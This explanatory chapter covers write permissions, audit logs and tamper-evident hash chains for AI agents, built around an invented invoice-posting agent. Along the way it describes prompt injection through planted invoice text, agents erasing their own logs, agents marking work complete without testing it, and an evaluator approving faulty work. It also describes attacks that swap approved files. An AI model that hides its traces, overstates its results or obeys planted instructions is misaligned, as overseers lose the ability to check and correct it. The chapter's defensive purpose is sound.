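# Write Permissions and Audit Trails for AI Agents Acting on Records

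## Agents, records and the ways of writing to them

An AI agent is a language model that carries out multi-step tasks by calling tools, which are programs that read and change things outside the model. Companies have set agents to work on code, customer databases, case files and accounts, where they write to records that other people rely on. A write permission determines what an agent may do to such a record. An audit trail is a log from which someone other than the actor can establish who did what, when and on whose authority. Both ideas predate AI agents. Accountants, hospitals and database engineers have long restricted who may alter a record, and regulators in finance and medicine require a history of alterations. But a single agent may do the work, write the account of that work and be technically able to change both.

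### The agent loop

A language model produces text and nothing else. Anthropic's *How tool use works*, a guide for developers who build on the company's Claude models, describes the step from text to action as a contract. The developer lists the available operations and the form their inputs must take, and the model picks among them. "The model never runs anything on its own." Ordinary code does that, in a program around the model that engineers call the harness. One task runs like this:

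1. The harness sends the model the user's request, some standing instructions and a description of each tool.
2. The model returns either a final answer or a structured request that names a tool and its arguments.
3. The harness runs the tool, which may query a database, send an email or update a record.
4. The harness adds the result to the earlier text and sends everything back to the model.
5. The cycle repeats until the model returns text without a tool request, or until some limit stops it.

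Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes the same cycle in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and explains how Codex handles long runs. A single turn can include hundreds of tool calls, and each result lengthens the text for the next step. The context window, the text a model can see at one step, has a fixed maximum length. Before a long run reaches that limit, Codex replaces the accumulated text with a shorter list of items (engineers call this compaction). Part of that list is an encrypted block that a person cannot read. The context window is therefore an unreliable record of what an agent did an hour ago. *Scaling Managed Agents*, Anthropic's engineering post on its hosted agent service, adds that compacted messages can be recovered only if they were stored elsewhere.

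The most important moment for permissions comes between steps 2 and 3. *Subjects, Not Authors* (2026) calls it the execution boundary, the line between "the model decided to do this" and "this happened", and holds that enforcement is possible only there. Until the harness acts, a request to delete a ledger entry is only text, and the harness can refuse it, pass it to a person or log it before acting.

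The model receives only the result that the harness returns, so if a posting tool returns "done" after the database has rejected the entry, everything the model writes afterwards relies on a false report. Bolin points out that a coding agent's main output is often the files it changes, but each turn still ends with a message to the user, such as "I added the architecture.md you asked for". That message is the agent's claim about a change, and checking it requires a separate record.

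### An accounts agent and its three kinds of record

In an invented example, a wholesaler uses an agent to post supplier invoices. On 3 March a supplier, Marlow Paper, emails an invoice for £1,840 of packing paper. The agent calls one tool to read the PDF, a second to find the matching purchase order and a third to post the amount to the ledger. A similar commercial product is the agent described in Microsoft's *Set up Payables Agent*, which processes emailed PDF invoices from suppliers in the accounting system Business Central. According to Microsoft, it matches invoice lines to accounts using mapping tables, past data and a language model, asks a person when it finds no matching supplier or account, and displays a timeline of the key steps that the agent and people took. Microsoft also tells customers always to review the agent's drafts before approval, whereas the wholesaler's agent posts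 directly to the ledger.

Its work leaves a log, a set of notes and an output.

The log is the time-ordered record of what the agent saw, did and got back. For the Marlow invoice, it holds the text of the PDF, the request to post and its arguments, the accounting system's reply, and the time of each. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) calls for developers to record more than this, including the plans an agent rejected and how retrieved information influenced its decisions. In Anthropic's hosted service, the harness writes the log as the loop runs. In other designs, the agent's own software writes the log to the same disk as everything else the agent can access.

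The notes are text that the agent writes for its own later use. The next invoice from Marlow may arrive in a new session with an empty context window, so the agent keeps a short file on each supplier: "Marlow Paper: charge to packaging. Sends reminders that look like new invoices." In *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems*, Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues (2026) examined four open-source assistants that people run on their own machines. They found that all four organise memory in text files and keep lasting lessons separate from daily ones. They warn that when an agent condenses its memory, a tool error or a planted instruction may remain and affect its later behaviour. A wrong account number in the Marlow file would make the agent use the wrong account for every future Marlow invoice.

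The agent's output here is the ledger entry, which adds £1,840 to packaging costs and £1,840 to what the firm owes Marlow. A clerk uses the entry to pay the supplier, and the firm uses it to prepare its tax return. If the agent swaps two digits and posts £1,480, the clerk underpays, and Marlow complains in June, long after the session has closed.

The log is for people who check the agent, the notes are for the agent itself in later sessions, and the ledger is for people who may not know that an agent was involved. An agent can run without a log, so a harness that loses its log keeps posting invoices, and the loss may go unnoticed until somebody needs the log. Pirch and colleagues class log files as state that a system can delete at the end of the loop, and they rate system logging as missing in three of the four assistants they assessed and partial in the fourth.

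### Create, append, amend, delete

A write right is permission to do one of four things to a record. To create is to start a record that did not exist. To append is to add an entry to an existing record and leave the earlier entries as they were. To amend is to change the content of an existing entry, and to delete is to remove an entry or the whole record. In the accounts example the four look like this:

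| Right | Log of steps | Notes on a supplier | Ledger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Create | Open a log for a new session | Start a file on a new supplier | Open an account for that supplier |
| Append | Add a line after each tool call | Add that Marlow sends reminders | Post an invoice |
| Amend | Change the amount in last week's line | Replace an outdated account number | Overwrite £1,480 with £1,840 |
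| Delete | Remove the lines on a failed posting | Drop the file on a supplier that has closed | Remove a duplicate posting |

An administrator can grant these rights separately. A record that allows new entries but no amendment or deletion is called append-only. Linux, for instance, has a setting that lets programs add to the end of a file but not overwrite its existing contents. But many tools combine the rights. A tool that "writes a file" commonly replaces all of the file's contents, so an agent given that tool to add one line to the Marlow notes can also erase them.

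The rights also overlap in effect. An agent allowed to delete and create can amend an entry by replacing it with a different one, unless the system keeps the old entry's identity and date. An agent allowed to amend can come close to deleting an entry by emptying it. Appending also carries risks, since an agent can append a forged invoice and the clerk will pay it, but an append-only ledger keeps the forged posting there for someone to find.

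When a log is called append-only, it should also be clear to whom that restriction applies. Anthropic's *The evolution of agentic surfaces* (2026) describes the session in its hosted service as an append-only log of every model call, tool call and result, held outside the process that runs the agent. The post adds that the history persists unless the customer deletes the session. Anyone relying on such a log to check the customer, such as an outside auditor, would want to know that it is append-only while the agent runs but that the customer can delete it.

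### Where a right takes effect

"The agent may not amend a posted ledger entry" is a rule, and a firm can put it into force at several layers.

The easiest control to add is a sentence in the prompt. It has some effect, because models mostly follow instructions, but it doesn't change what the agent is technically able to do. Anthropic makes this point about the permission rules of Claude Code, its coding agent: instructions in the prompt shape what the model tries to do but don't change what the program allows. Pirch and colleagues add that later text in the context window can override these instructions. In the accounts case, that text might be a line that a fraudster has added to an invoice, telling the model reading it to raise an earlier posting (security researchers call this prompt injection). Prompt-based controls are also hard to maintain. *Beyond Document Retrieval*, a 2026 paper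 on agents that query company data, warns that when the model decides what a user may see, "every prompt change becomes a possible security regression". The same would apply to what an agent may write.

Application code is a firmer control. The harness compares each request with a list of rules before running it. Claude Code first checks the rules that deny a request, then those that ask a person, then those that allow it, and applies the first match. A rule can be narrow. One of Anthropic's examples leaves the command-line tool available but blocks any call that begins with the command for removing files. But each check covers only a particular path. According to the University of Vermont's guidance, Claude Code's operating-system sandbox, a confined environment for running commands, covers command-line programs and whatever they start, but not the built-in tool for reading files. By Bolin's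 account, Codex's sandbox similarly applies to its own command-line tool, while tools from outside servers must enforce their own limits. The wholesaler might block the tool that amends ledger entries and forget that the agent can also write a short script that opens the database.

A permission set in the database or file system applies to every tool and script that connects under the agent's account. Most databases, for example, let an administrator grant the right to insert rows without the right to update or delete them. A lecture at UT Austin describes this kind of limit as "Enforced by the OS, not by good intentions." The limit fails if the agent can use an account with more permissions. In the early design of Anthropic's hosted service, the code that Claude wrote ran in the same container as the credentials, so an attacker could obtain them just by injecting an instruction that got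 Claude to read its own environment. Anthropic considered giving the agent weaker credentials but judged that this relied on a guess about what a model could do with them, so it moved the credentials to where the agent could not reach them.

The strictest layer is a separate computer on which the agent has no account. The harness sends each log entry there, and a program on that computer accepts only new entries. The computer stores whatever it receives, so a faulty harness can still send a false entry or fail to send one. Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, therefore ask who wrote a record and who could change it, and prefer to compare records from different writers. For the wholesaler, the bank's own statement of what left the account is valuable evidence because no part of the agent's software produces it.

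Pirch and colleagues report that in all four assistants they studied, the check on file access runs at the same privilege level as the code that processes incoming text, so anything that subverts one may also subvert the other. Their sample leaves out hosted services and coding agents, which they regard as more tightly controlled, so the finding should not be extended to those. They draw a more general design rule from it, which is that a system should treat the model as an operating system treats an untrusted user and place the limits in a layer below the model.

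### What a later reader can establish

Permission settings are evidence of what an agent could do, but as Zhao and colleagues put it, only the record of a run shows what the agent did. Several kinds of record could arguably serve this purpose, and people often use their names loosely. A fair test is to ask what the wholesaler's auditor could learn from each when reviewing Marlow's complaint in June.

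Engineers use a debugging log to fix faults. The auditor might learn from it that the posting tool timed out at 10:02 and succeeded at 10:03. But engineers choose its contents for their own purposes, often discard it after days or weeks, and have little reason to note who allowed the agent to post without review. A backup is a copy of the ledger at one moment, from which the firm can restore lost data. The auditor can learn from it that the ledger held £1,480 at midnight on 3 March, but not who entered that amount or whether any change was made and reversed between two backups.

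A version history keeps every earlier text of a record that can be changed. If somebody altered the Marlow entry in April, the auditor can read both amounts and usually find the account that made the change, but not the reason or the authority for it unless someone wrote them down. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) describes the same gap in the tools that AI developers already use, which track code, data and settings closely but often omit who approved a change and on what conditions. The paper defines an audit trail as a chronological, tamper-evident record that links technical events to approvals, waivers and named owners. A record is tamper-evident if later alterations leave a detectable trace, for example through a hash chain, in which each entry carries a fingerprint of the one before. The paper is mainly about the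 life of a model, from training to monitoring, but the wholesaler needs the same link for single actions, connecting each posting to the rule it was made under and the manager who approved that rule.

Authority is the part that an agent can most easily record in error. Zhao and colleagues constructed a teaching case in which an agent emails a document to a journalist after a user clicks to confirm in the chat window. The agent's log contains the confirmation, but the firm's authorization server, which issues the permissions that count under the firm's policy, has no matching grant. Assuming the server's log is complete, they conclude that the email broke the policy. Similarly, if the accounts agent's log contains "approved by finance manager", the auditor has only the agent's report of an approval and would still want the record that the approval system wrote.

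One file can serve several of these purposes. Anthropic's session log lets a new harness resume after a crash, helps engineers debug and lets readers reconstruct a run. It also counts as an audit trail only if it identifies who authorised each action and the people under scrutiny cannot alter it.

### Reach and repair

An agent should not be able to change or delete the records that people use to check it. If the accounts agent could amend its log, the line with £1,480 in it might be gone by June. An agent can destroy evidence without any bad intent, as a side effect of tidying its files or retrying a failed write. Deletion can do more harm than that, as it did at the company PocketOS.

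But an agent that cannot change anything cannot repair its own errors. If it detects the swapped digits an hour after posting, it can only tell a person, who may not act before the clerk pays. A wrong line in the Marlow notes would keep misdirecting invoices until somebody edited the file by hand, which is the sort of work a firm with hundreds of suppliers bought the agent to avoid.

Existing systems already treat the records differently. Anthropic's hosted service keeps the session log append-only, but also runs a scheduled process that reads past sessions and revises the agent's memory based on them. *Provably Auditable and Safe LLM Agents from Human-Authored Ontologies*, a 2026 design paper, goes further by allowing its working agents only to propose changes. A supervising component accepts or declines each proposal and appends exactly one entry to a log from which nothing is removed,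 including the reason if it declines. An agent can therefore get a mistake corrected without having permission to amend the record. The supervising component must then catch any bad changes, and it accepts a change if the change preserves a set of formal rules. A rule that both sides of a ledger entry must match would have let the £1,480 through.

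## Who should be able to write to which record

When Marlow Paper complains in June, the wholesaler's auditor will open the agent's log to find out how £1,840 became £1,480. The log can settle the matter only if it still holds what the harness wrote in March. The argument for denying an agent any means of changing its own log runs as follows:

1. The log exists so that somebody can check the agent.
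2. Whoever can alter the log decides what the check finds.
3. The agent may be mistaken, text that it reads may manipulate it, or its training may have rewarded it for looking good.
4. The agent should therefore not be able to amend or delete entries in its own log.

The conclusion covers amending and deleting only. Reading the log and appending to it are separate questions.

### Testing the premises

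The log has uses besides checking the agent, but they require only permission to read it. In Managed Agents, Anthropic's hosted service, the harness can also fetch earlier events for the model, such as the steps just before a particular action. Because the model's context window is limited, a long run has to be cut down. The harness can do this by shortening or rearranging a copy of the events before the model sees them, which leaves the stored log unchanged. Anthropic's reason for this design has little to do with auditing. Nobody can tell in advance which parts of a run later steps will need, so a permanent cut may remove one of them.

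The principle that whoever can alter a log controls the check it provides predates AI agents. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) includes it in its catalogue of security controls, *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (SP 800-53). One entry, reproduced in CSF Tools' *AU-9(4): Access by Subset of Privileged Users*, covers people who have privileged access to a system and are also subject to its audits. They may make the audit information unreliable by modifying records or inhibiting the audit. Similarly, an agent that cannot edit a log may still be able to stop the program that writes it. The parent control, AU-9, therefore covers logging tools as well as records, and counts log settings as audit information, according to STIGViewer's *Protection of Audit Information*.

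Other records can limit what an agent is able to hide by changing its own log. If the agent deleted the log of a payment, the bank's statement would still show the money leaving. But the bank has no record of the invoice text that the model read, or of the purchase order it matched. Giving the agent write access to the log also makes more work for the auditor, even if the agent never alters anything. The auditor cannot tell an untouched log from an edited one, and so has to confirm each important line from another source.

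Anthropic's *Harness design for long-running application development* (2026) describes agents that confidently praised their own output even when a person would have found it obviously mediocre. The problem was worst in visual design, which has no definitive test, but agents also showed poor judgement on tasks with checkable results. The post is one engineer's account of working with the company's Claude models and gives no error rates. Still, an agent allowed to amend its own log would use the same judgement to decide which lines to keep. It might remove the record of a failed posting because a later attempt succeeded, even though the failed attempt might be what caused a duplicate payment.

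Manipulation of the agent is a more direct danger. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) says that prompt injection could, for example, make Claude Code delete files the user never meant to delete. A log stored on the same disk could be deleted the same way. A fraudster who plants an instruction in an invoice has a particular reason to want the log gone, because it contains the text of the invoice, including the instruction.

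Developers train models by scoring their work and reinforcing whatever scores well, so if the score depends on the record of a run, improving the record is one way to raise it. A model could learn to do this without anything like a wish to deceive. According to The Straits Times' *Rogue OpenAI agents covered up tracks after hacking government websites, report says*, the cybersecurity firm Asymmetric Security reported on 1 October 2026 that OpenAI agents had tried to erase traces of their own activity, but could not determine whether they did so deliberately. OpenAI had acknowledged in August, according to the same article, that its models had sometimes tried, without success, to erase or modify their activity logs in internal tests.

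Intent matters for judging the models but much less for setting write permissions, because the auditor faces the same gap either way. The argument needs only one of the three possibilities in its third premise to be real, and ordinary error would be enough.

### Annotations, secrets and the operator

An agent may need to comment on its log, which it can do by adding new entries without editing old ones. Suppose the accounts agent notices at 11:00 that it swapped two digits in an amount it posted at 10:03. The 10:03 entry is still correct, because the agent did post £1,480 at that time. The agent can report the mistake in a new entry that refers to the old one, so that anyone reading the log knows about it.

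The objection therefore supports letting the agent append to the log, but even that needs a limit. The harness should write the annotation into the log and mark it as coming from the agent, so that no reader mistakes the agent's claim for something the harness observed. This limit matters more where other programs read the log to decide what to permit, because an agent that could append freely could add an approval for itself.

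Logs also pick up secrets by accident. A database error may include a password, or a supplier may attach the wrong PDF and send an employee's bank details. Leaving this material in a widely readable log does harm, so somebody needs the power to remove it. But if the agent could delete any line it considered sensitive, an attacker could get a line deleted by planting an instruction that describes it as sensitive. The agent can instead report the line, and a person or a separate program can redact it, removing the content but keeping a record that the entry existed.

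Keeping secrets from reaching the log is better still. In Managed Agents, the access tokens for many outside services stay in a vault. When the model calls such a service, a proxy fetches the token and makes the call, so the harness never receives the token and cannot log it. This protects only credentials that the system manages, and bank details in the body of an invoice will still go into the log.

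The remaining objection is that the operator, here the wholesaler's own administrator, could alter the log too. This is true, and it is a reason to restrict the administrator as well. NIST's catalogue has several measures for the purpose:

- *AU-9 Protection of Audit Information*, a copy of the control's text, includes an option that requires two authorised people to approve the movement or deletion of audit records. It suggests rotating the role among staff to make collusion harder, and waives the rule where public or environmental safety demands an immediate response.
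- The same text allows organisations to give some privileged users read-only access.
- Open Security Architecture lists further options, among them storage media that accept each entry only once and a repository on a physically different system from the one under audit.

NIST calls for a separate repository for audit records only in high-impact systems, although it requires systems at every impact level to protect audit information. A small wholesaler following NIST's catalogue might well leave its administrator with full control of the log.

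Restricting only the agent's write access would still be worthwhile because the agent, unlike an administrator, reads text from strangers all day and acts on it within seconds. The firm usually wants to find its agent's errors, though it may not once an error becomes embarrassing or expensive. A log that only the firm can alter is therefore fairly good evidence for the firm but weaker evidence for Marlow.

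### Recording from outside the agent

If an agent cannot edit a log, something else has to write it. Anthropic described one such arrangement in its 8 April 2026 account of Managed Agents. The service separates the session log, the harness and the sandbox where the model's code runs, so that each can fail or be replaced without disrupting the others.

The first version put all three in a single container, a self-contained package of software that runs as a unit. By Anthropic's account, this went wrong in several ways:

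- When a container failed, the session went with it.
- When a session got stuck, engineers could not tell why. A bug in the harness, a lost network packet and a dead container all looked the same from outside. To learn more, they had to open a command line inside the container, which often held users' data as well, and so in practice they could not debug it.
- The harness assumed that everything the model worked on was in the same container. Customers who wanted the agent to work inside their own private networks had to connect those networks to Anthropic's or run the harness themselves.
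- The container also held access tokens, and an attacker who stole them could start new sessions without restrictions and hand work to those.

None of these failures involved an agent editing its own log. Anthropic moved the log out so that it would survive crashes, and protection against such edits seems to be a valuable by-product.

In the new version, the harness calls the sandbox like any other tool, sending a name and an input and getting back a string. If the sandbox fails, the harness catches the failure as a tool error and reports it to the model, which may request a new sandbox. The harness also writes the session's events, through a call named emitEvent. In the interfaces Anthropic describes, the sandboxed code has no corresponding call, so it can return any text, but the harness writes the entry.

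Separating the parts, including the log, also shortened the wait for the first piece of output. The model can now start work without waiting for a container, and Anthropic reports that the median wait fell by roughly 60% and the 95th percentile by more than 90%.

This arrangement is limited because the harness records only its request and the string of text that came back, not what happened in between. If the accounts agent runs a script that changes ten ledger rows but prints "1 row updated", the log will contain the false message and the request, including the script if the agent wrote it there. If the script downloaded further instructions while running, even a careful reader could not reconstruct the change from the log. The auditor would need a record made where the change took effect, such as the database's own list of transactions.

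### Least privilege and separation of duties

Moving the log protects only the log. Two older principles can guide write permissions for the ledger and everything else the agent touches. Least privilege means giving each person or program only the rights that its task requires. Separation of duties means dividing a sensitive task so that no single party can both propose an action and approve it. NIST's catalogue lists separation of duties as control AC-5, and its guidance on audit records applies the idea to logs by distinguishing audit-related privileges from other privileges.

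The accounts agent shows why both least privilege and separation of duties are necessary. Its task is to post invoices from known suppliers, so least privilege lets it append entries to existing accounts but not delete any. Whether it should also open accounts for new suppliers is less obvious, since someone has to. Accountants have long kept that job away from whoever enters the invoices, because a clerk who does both can invent a supplier and bill the firm in its name. If an agent had both permissions, one convincing forged invoice could lead it to open an account for a fake supplier and post the bill. Separation of duties would let the agent propose the new account but have someone else open it.

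Dividing duties among several agents is harder than dividing them among people. Jing's paper, discussed below, cites Microsoft guidance describing financial firms that use one agent to prepare transactions and another to validate them. It also cites a warning from the risk company Kovrr that separation of duties works for people because they cannot approve their own requests, whereas agents can route approvals through one another. Two agents built on the same model may also miss the same errors. One solution is to have ordinary code do the approving.

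Jing (2026), in *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents*, built and tested such a system. It has four roles:

1. A planner drafts an action, either as a command or as a structured request with a fixed list of operations and full file paths.
2. A policy gate compares the action with a file of 17 rules and returns "allow", "ask" or "deny". "Ask" requires a person to approve on the spot, and silence counts as refusal.
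3. An executor, which holds the actual privileges, checks the approval again and runs the action.
4. An auditor reviews the ledger (Jing's name for the system's log) on a schedule and reports anything unresolved.

The agent cannot write to the gate, the rules or the ledger. Each decision and each execution adds an entry to the ledger.

An approval in this system covers the exact bytes of the file that the executor will run, and it works only once. Jing added both conditions after tests showed they were needed. An earlier version checked only the description of the action, so an attacker could get a harmless file approved and then swap it. In two of seven tests of this attack, the swapped file deleted a decoy. Another version blocked only 77.8% of attempts to reuse an approval. Making each approval single-use raised that to 100%.

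When the executor uses an approval, it records the use in the ledger, and later checks look for that record. An agent with permission to delete ledger entries could make a used approval valid again by deleting the record of its use.

### What the gate buys and what it costs

Jing tested eight versions of the system on 313 cases. They include 54 ordinary tasks, 74 openly dangerous operations and 122 attempts to get a forbidden action past the rules by disguising it. Five of the disguised attempts could never have run at all, which leaves 117. The rest of the cases involve tampering with approvals or breaking parts of the system on purpose. The main versions compare like this:

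| Version | Disguised attacks that got through | Ordinary tasks wrongly refused |
|---|---|---|
| No controls | 98.3% | 0% |
| Rules applied to the text of commands | 43.6% | 0% |
| Full gate, executor and auditor | 30.8% | 0% |
| The same with file checks and an operating-system sandbox | 7.7% | 11.1% |

The drop from 30.8% to 7.7% came from the sandbox, since the file checks changed none of these cases. Jing says this and warns against attributing the whole improvement to the division of roles, because this part of it came from the operating system. The sandbox also caused all the refusals of ordinary work, six out of 54. This was partly because the gate allowed work in the temporary folder but the sandbox did not, so a task could pass the gate and then fail. Making the two settings agree could probably recover some of the lost usefulness.

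The final version's "false allow" rate, which gets less attention in the paper, is still 23.0%, consistent with 17 of the 74 openly dangerous operations. Jing counts every "ask" as if the action had gone ahead, because an agent might grant its own request. The rate would presumably be lower if a person read and answered the requests.

The same way of counting affects Jing's comparison with prompts. Three commercial models were told to seek explicit approval before any dangerous action, and then judged 150 cases five times each. By Jing's count, they permitted 78.1% of the dangerous operations. But this count treats asking the user for confirmation as permission, even though the instruction requires the model to ask. The 78.1% is therefore a worst case for an agent running with nobody present. The models were also inconsistent, a finding that does not depend on this assumption. Even with the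 setting that should make answers most repeatable, they gave the same decision all five times in only 48.7% to 71.3% of cases, whereas a rule in code returns the same decision every time.

The 7.7% is limited evidence because Jing, an independent researcher, tested a self-built system on one Windows computer. The test cases were fixed in advance, but Jing also used them to find and repair defects, and the main results are for the fourth version, scored on the same cases. The 7.7% also comes from a simulation of the sandbox. When Jing ran 94 of the attacks for real, 66 gave the sandbox something to stop, and five of those 66 (7.6%) took effect. The rates nearly agree, but none of those five attacks was among the five that the simulation had predicted. The real run supports the broad claim that the sandbox stops most such attacks. In 88 valid comparisons, removing the sandbox let through 45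 attacks that it had refused. But the real run gives little reason to rely on the simulation to predict the outcome of any particular attack.

In one of the five real failures, Jing found that a sandbox could stop an agent from writing to a file but still let it delete the file, contrary to an assumption in the simulation. The sandbox blocked writing anywhere outside the agent's working folder, but blocked deletion only on the drive that contained that folder. On another drive, a command deleted a decoy file and reported no error. If a firm using this sandbox had moved its log to a second drive for safety, the agent could not have amended the log but could have deleted it. Administrators should test each right separately, on the machine where the agent will run.

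Jing's experiment is designed on the assumption that the agent cannot alter the gate, the rules or the ledger, so it provides no evidence about how well that boundary holds elsewhere. The ledger was complete when actions happened one at a time, but when several programs wrote to it at once, it lost entries until Jing added a lock.

### A right limited to one field

The gate decides on whole actions, but least privilege can also apply to parts of a record. Anthropic's *Effective harnesses for long-running agents* (November 2025) gives a good example from coding projects that take many sessions. Anthropic found that an agent in a later session would sometimes see from the existing code that much of the work was done and declare the whole project finished.

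The remedy was to have the first session turn the user's request into a file of required features, over 200 of them for a copy of the claude.ai website. Each entry has a category, a description, test steps and a field named "passes", which starts as false. One entry requires a "New Chat" button to create a fresh conversation and gives the steps for checking that it does. Later sessions choose a feature, build it and change "passes" to true. According to Zapvol's *Long-Running Harness*, a summary of the design, they may change nothing else in the file. Limiting the right to amend to this one field lets the agent report progress without changing what counts as progress.

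Enforcement of the limit depends mainly on an instruction, which ZenML's *Long-Running Agent Harness for Multi-Context Software Development* (2025) quotes as "It is unacceptable to remove or edit tests". Anthropic also chose JSON, a strict format for structured data, because the model was less likely to change or delete entries there than in Markdown, a format for ordinary text. The format does not prevent destructive edits, as a write-up of a conference talk by AI Engineer (2026) also points out.

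The sample code that accompanies the post has technical safeguards. ZengLeiPro's *Autonomous Coding Agent Demo*, a public copy of the code, lists a command sandbox, a restriction of file operations to the project folder, and a short list of permitted commands. None of these specifically protects the feature list, which is in the project folder, where the agent can edit files. As documented, then, only the instruction keeps the agent from changing the test steps.

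The agent's work is tracked in Git, so a reviewer could compare the current list with the first saved version and find any altered description. But the sample code also lets the agent run Git commands, and Git has commands that rewrite history. A more secure design would keep the list outside the project folder and give the agent a tool that accepts only a feature's number and "true" or "false". The harness would then make the change, and the agent would have no other way to reach the file. A programmer could build such a tool with little work.

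Even if perfectly enforced, the narrow write permission would protect the criteria from the agent but leave it in control of the most important value, whether a feature is marked complete. ZenML reports that Claude tended to mark features as complete without testing them as a user would. It ran some checks on the code but missed faults that appeared only in the browser. Anthropic says that giving the agent tools to operate a browser improved this a great deal, but it published no figures.

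In the later harness, Anthropic moved the verdict to a second agent. This evaluator operates the finished application in a browser, grades it against set criteria and sends it back if any grade falls below a threshold. At first, Anthropic's engineer watched it find real faults, decide they were not serious and approve the work anyway. Several rounds of adjustment made it stricter, though it still missed bugs in less obvious parts of the application. The engineer concluded that making a separate evaluator sceptical is much easier than making an agent critical of its own work.

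In one comparison, a single agent built a game-making program in which the game did not respond to the player's input. The full harness, with a planner and the evaluator, produced a version with a playable game but cost more than 20 times as much. With a newer model, the evaluator became unnecessary for tasks the model could already do reliably alone. That finding is about software quality, where an unnecessary check wastes money. It is a weaker reason to drop checks on payments or patient files, which firms keep to catch the rare bad case.

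### Applying the arguments to each record

All three lines of argument support roughly the same conclusion about the log. The harness or another program outside the agent's control should create the log and write its entries, and the agent should add at most marked annotations.

Notes are different because the agent is their main reader, and they soon go out of date if it cannot revise them. Revision is compatible with the argument about checking as long as the log captures each change. That argument would apply in full if somebody began to use the notes as evidence, for example if a manager accepted the line "Marlow's new bank details confirmed by phone" in place of a real confirmation. Separation of duties would then matter too, since the agent would in effect be approving its own payment.

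Write permissions for outputs are the hardest to settle, because the posted £1,480 is both a mistake that needs correcting and evidence of what the agent did. If the log and the earlier text of the entry survive where the agent cannot reach them, the check still works even if the agent can amend the ledger. But other people may already have acted on the entry, which is a reason to have another party approve the change. The table applies these arguments to the rights the agent would hold.

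| Argument | Log | Notes | Outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| The log must be able to check the agent | Append, for marked annotations only | All four, if the log captures each change | All four, if the log and earlier versions stay out of the agent's reach |
| Least privilege | Append, if the task calls for annotations | Create, append and amend; delete if the task includes clearing out old notes | Append for routine postings; amend only the fields that the task requires |
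| Separation of duties | Append, but never an entry that counts as an approval | All four, while nobody else relies on the notes | Append within set rules; create, amend and delete once another party approves |

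## Append-only logs and proof that nothing was changed

Even if the agent cannot change the log, the wholesaler's administrator still can. By June the administrator might have edited it to show the agent posting the correct £1,840. The accounting software would then seem responsible for the underpayment, and Marlow Paper could not tell that the log had been changed. The wholesaler can guard against this by storing the log where nobody can change it, or by adding values to the log that would reveal any later change.

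### Preventing a change and revealing one

With an append-only log, a program such as a database or an operating system rejects any request to change or remove an old entry. This stops only people who have to go through that program and cannot reconfigure it. On Linux, for example, an administrator can turn off a file's append-only setting, edit the file and turn the setting back on.

Write-once storage relies on the medium that holds the data to prevent overwriting. Schneier and Kelsey's *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines* lists recordable CDs, write-once disks and paper printouts as examples. It also mentions that Cliff Stoll, an astronomer who tracked an intruder through a laboratory's computers in the 1980s, attached a printer to a networked computer for this purpose. An administrator cannot overwrite a printed line, but can burn the paper or print a different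 version. Many products sold as write-once storage are ordinary hard disks with software that blocks overwriting, and an insider with full privileges and physical access to the disks can get around the software.

A tamper-evident log exposes later changes but doesn't prevent them. Schneier and Kelsey point out that no cryptographic method can stop someone from deleting entries; it can at most guarantee detection. Crosby and Wallach (2009) write in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* that "tamper-evidence requires auditing", because nobody will notice tampering in a log that nobody examines.

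| Type of log | What it prevents | What it reveals | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Append-only | Changes by anyone who must go through the controlling program | Nothing | Somebody gains the power to change the program's settings |
| Write-once | Overwriting, even by an administrator | Nothing | Somebody destroys or replaces the medium |
| Tamper-evident | Nothing | Later changes and deletions | Nobody checks, or the forger can also rewrite the values used for checking |

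A firm can combine all three, and the weaknesses in the last column are a good reason to do so.

### A hash chain on three entries

Tamper-evident logs depend on a hash function, which turns a text of any length into a short value of fixed length, often called a fingerprint. The same text always gives the same fingerprint. With a good function, nobody knows how to find a second text that gives the same one. In 1990 Stuart Haber and Scott Stornetta proposed protecting the dates of digital documents by linking their timestamps in a chain of hashes, and logs for AI agents now use the same construction. If H is the hash function and h(i) is the fingerprint stored with entry i, then

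h(i) = H(entry i, h(i−1)).

The first entry has no predecessor, so it uses an agreed starting value such as zero.

SHA-256, a common choice of function, produces values far too long to work out by hand, but a toy function can demonstrate the mechanism. Take the amount or reference number in the entry, add the previous fingerprint, multiply by 37 and keep the last three digits. On 3 March the harness wrote three entries about the Marlow invoice:

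| Entry | Content | Calculation | Fingerprint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10:01, read invoice for £1,840 | (1840 + 0) × 37 = 68,080 | 080 |
| 2 | 10:03, asked to post £1,480 | (1480 + 80) × 37 = 57,720 | 720 |
| 3 | 10:03, ledger replied "posted", number 5127 | (5127 + 720) × 37 = 216,339 | 339 |

Suppose somebody later changes entry 2 to £1,840. A checker who recalculates the chain from the start gets 080 for entry 1, which matches. Entry 2 now gives (1840 + 80) × 37 = 71,040, so its fingerprint is 040, but the stored value is 720. The checker then uses 040 in the calculation for entry 3, which gives (5127 + 40) × 37 = 191,179, so its fingerprint is 179 instead of the stored 339. The text of entry 3 hasn't changed, but its fingerprint no longer matches, and neither would that of any later entry. The first mismatch shows the checker where to look.

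If the forger also replaces the stored 720 with 040, entry 2 passes the check and the first mismatch moves to entry 3. To remove every mismatch, the forger has to recalculate each fingerprint from entry 2 to the end of the log.

The toy function would be useless in practice because too many texts share a fingerprint. An amount of £2,480 in entry 2 also gives the fingerprint 720, so a forger could add £1,000 without breaking the chain. Nobody has published two texts with the same SHA-256 fingerprint.

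### Why the chain needs a witness

Recalculating the rest of the chain takes a computer very little time. Because the function is public and the chain contains no secret, anyone who holds the whole file can change entry 2, replace the old values with 040 and 179, and hand over a log in which everything matches. They can delete entry 2 just as easily by linking entry 3 to entry 1 and storing the new result, 659. Cutting entries off the end requires no recalculation, since the shortened chain is still valid.

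An outside witness closes this gap by keeping two numbers, the count of entries and the latest fingerprint. Suppose the wholesaler's accountant received "3 entries, 339" on the evening of 3 March. By June the log may have 40,000 entries. The auditor recalculates the fingerprint for the first three and compares it with the accountant's note. The forged chain gives 179 instead of 339, so the auditor knows that somebody has changed at least one of the three entries, although not which one. The auditor needs the count to know where to stop, because the latest fingerprint changes with every new entry. With the count, the auditor can also detect that a log has become shorter.

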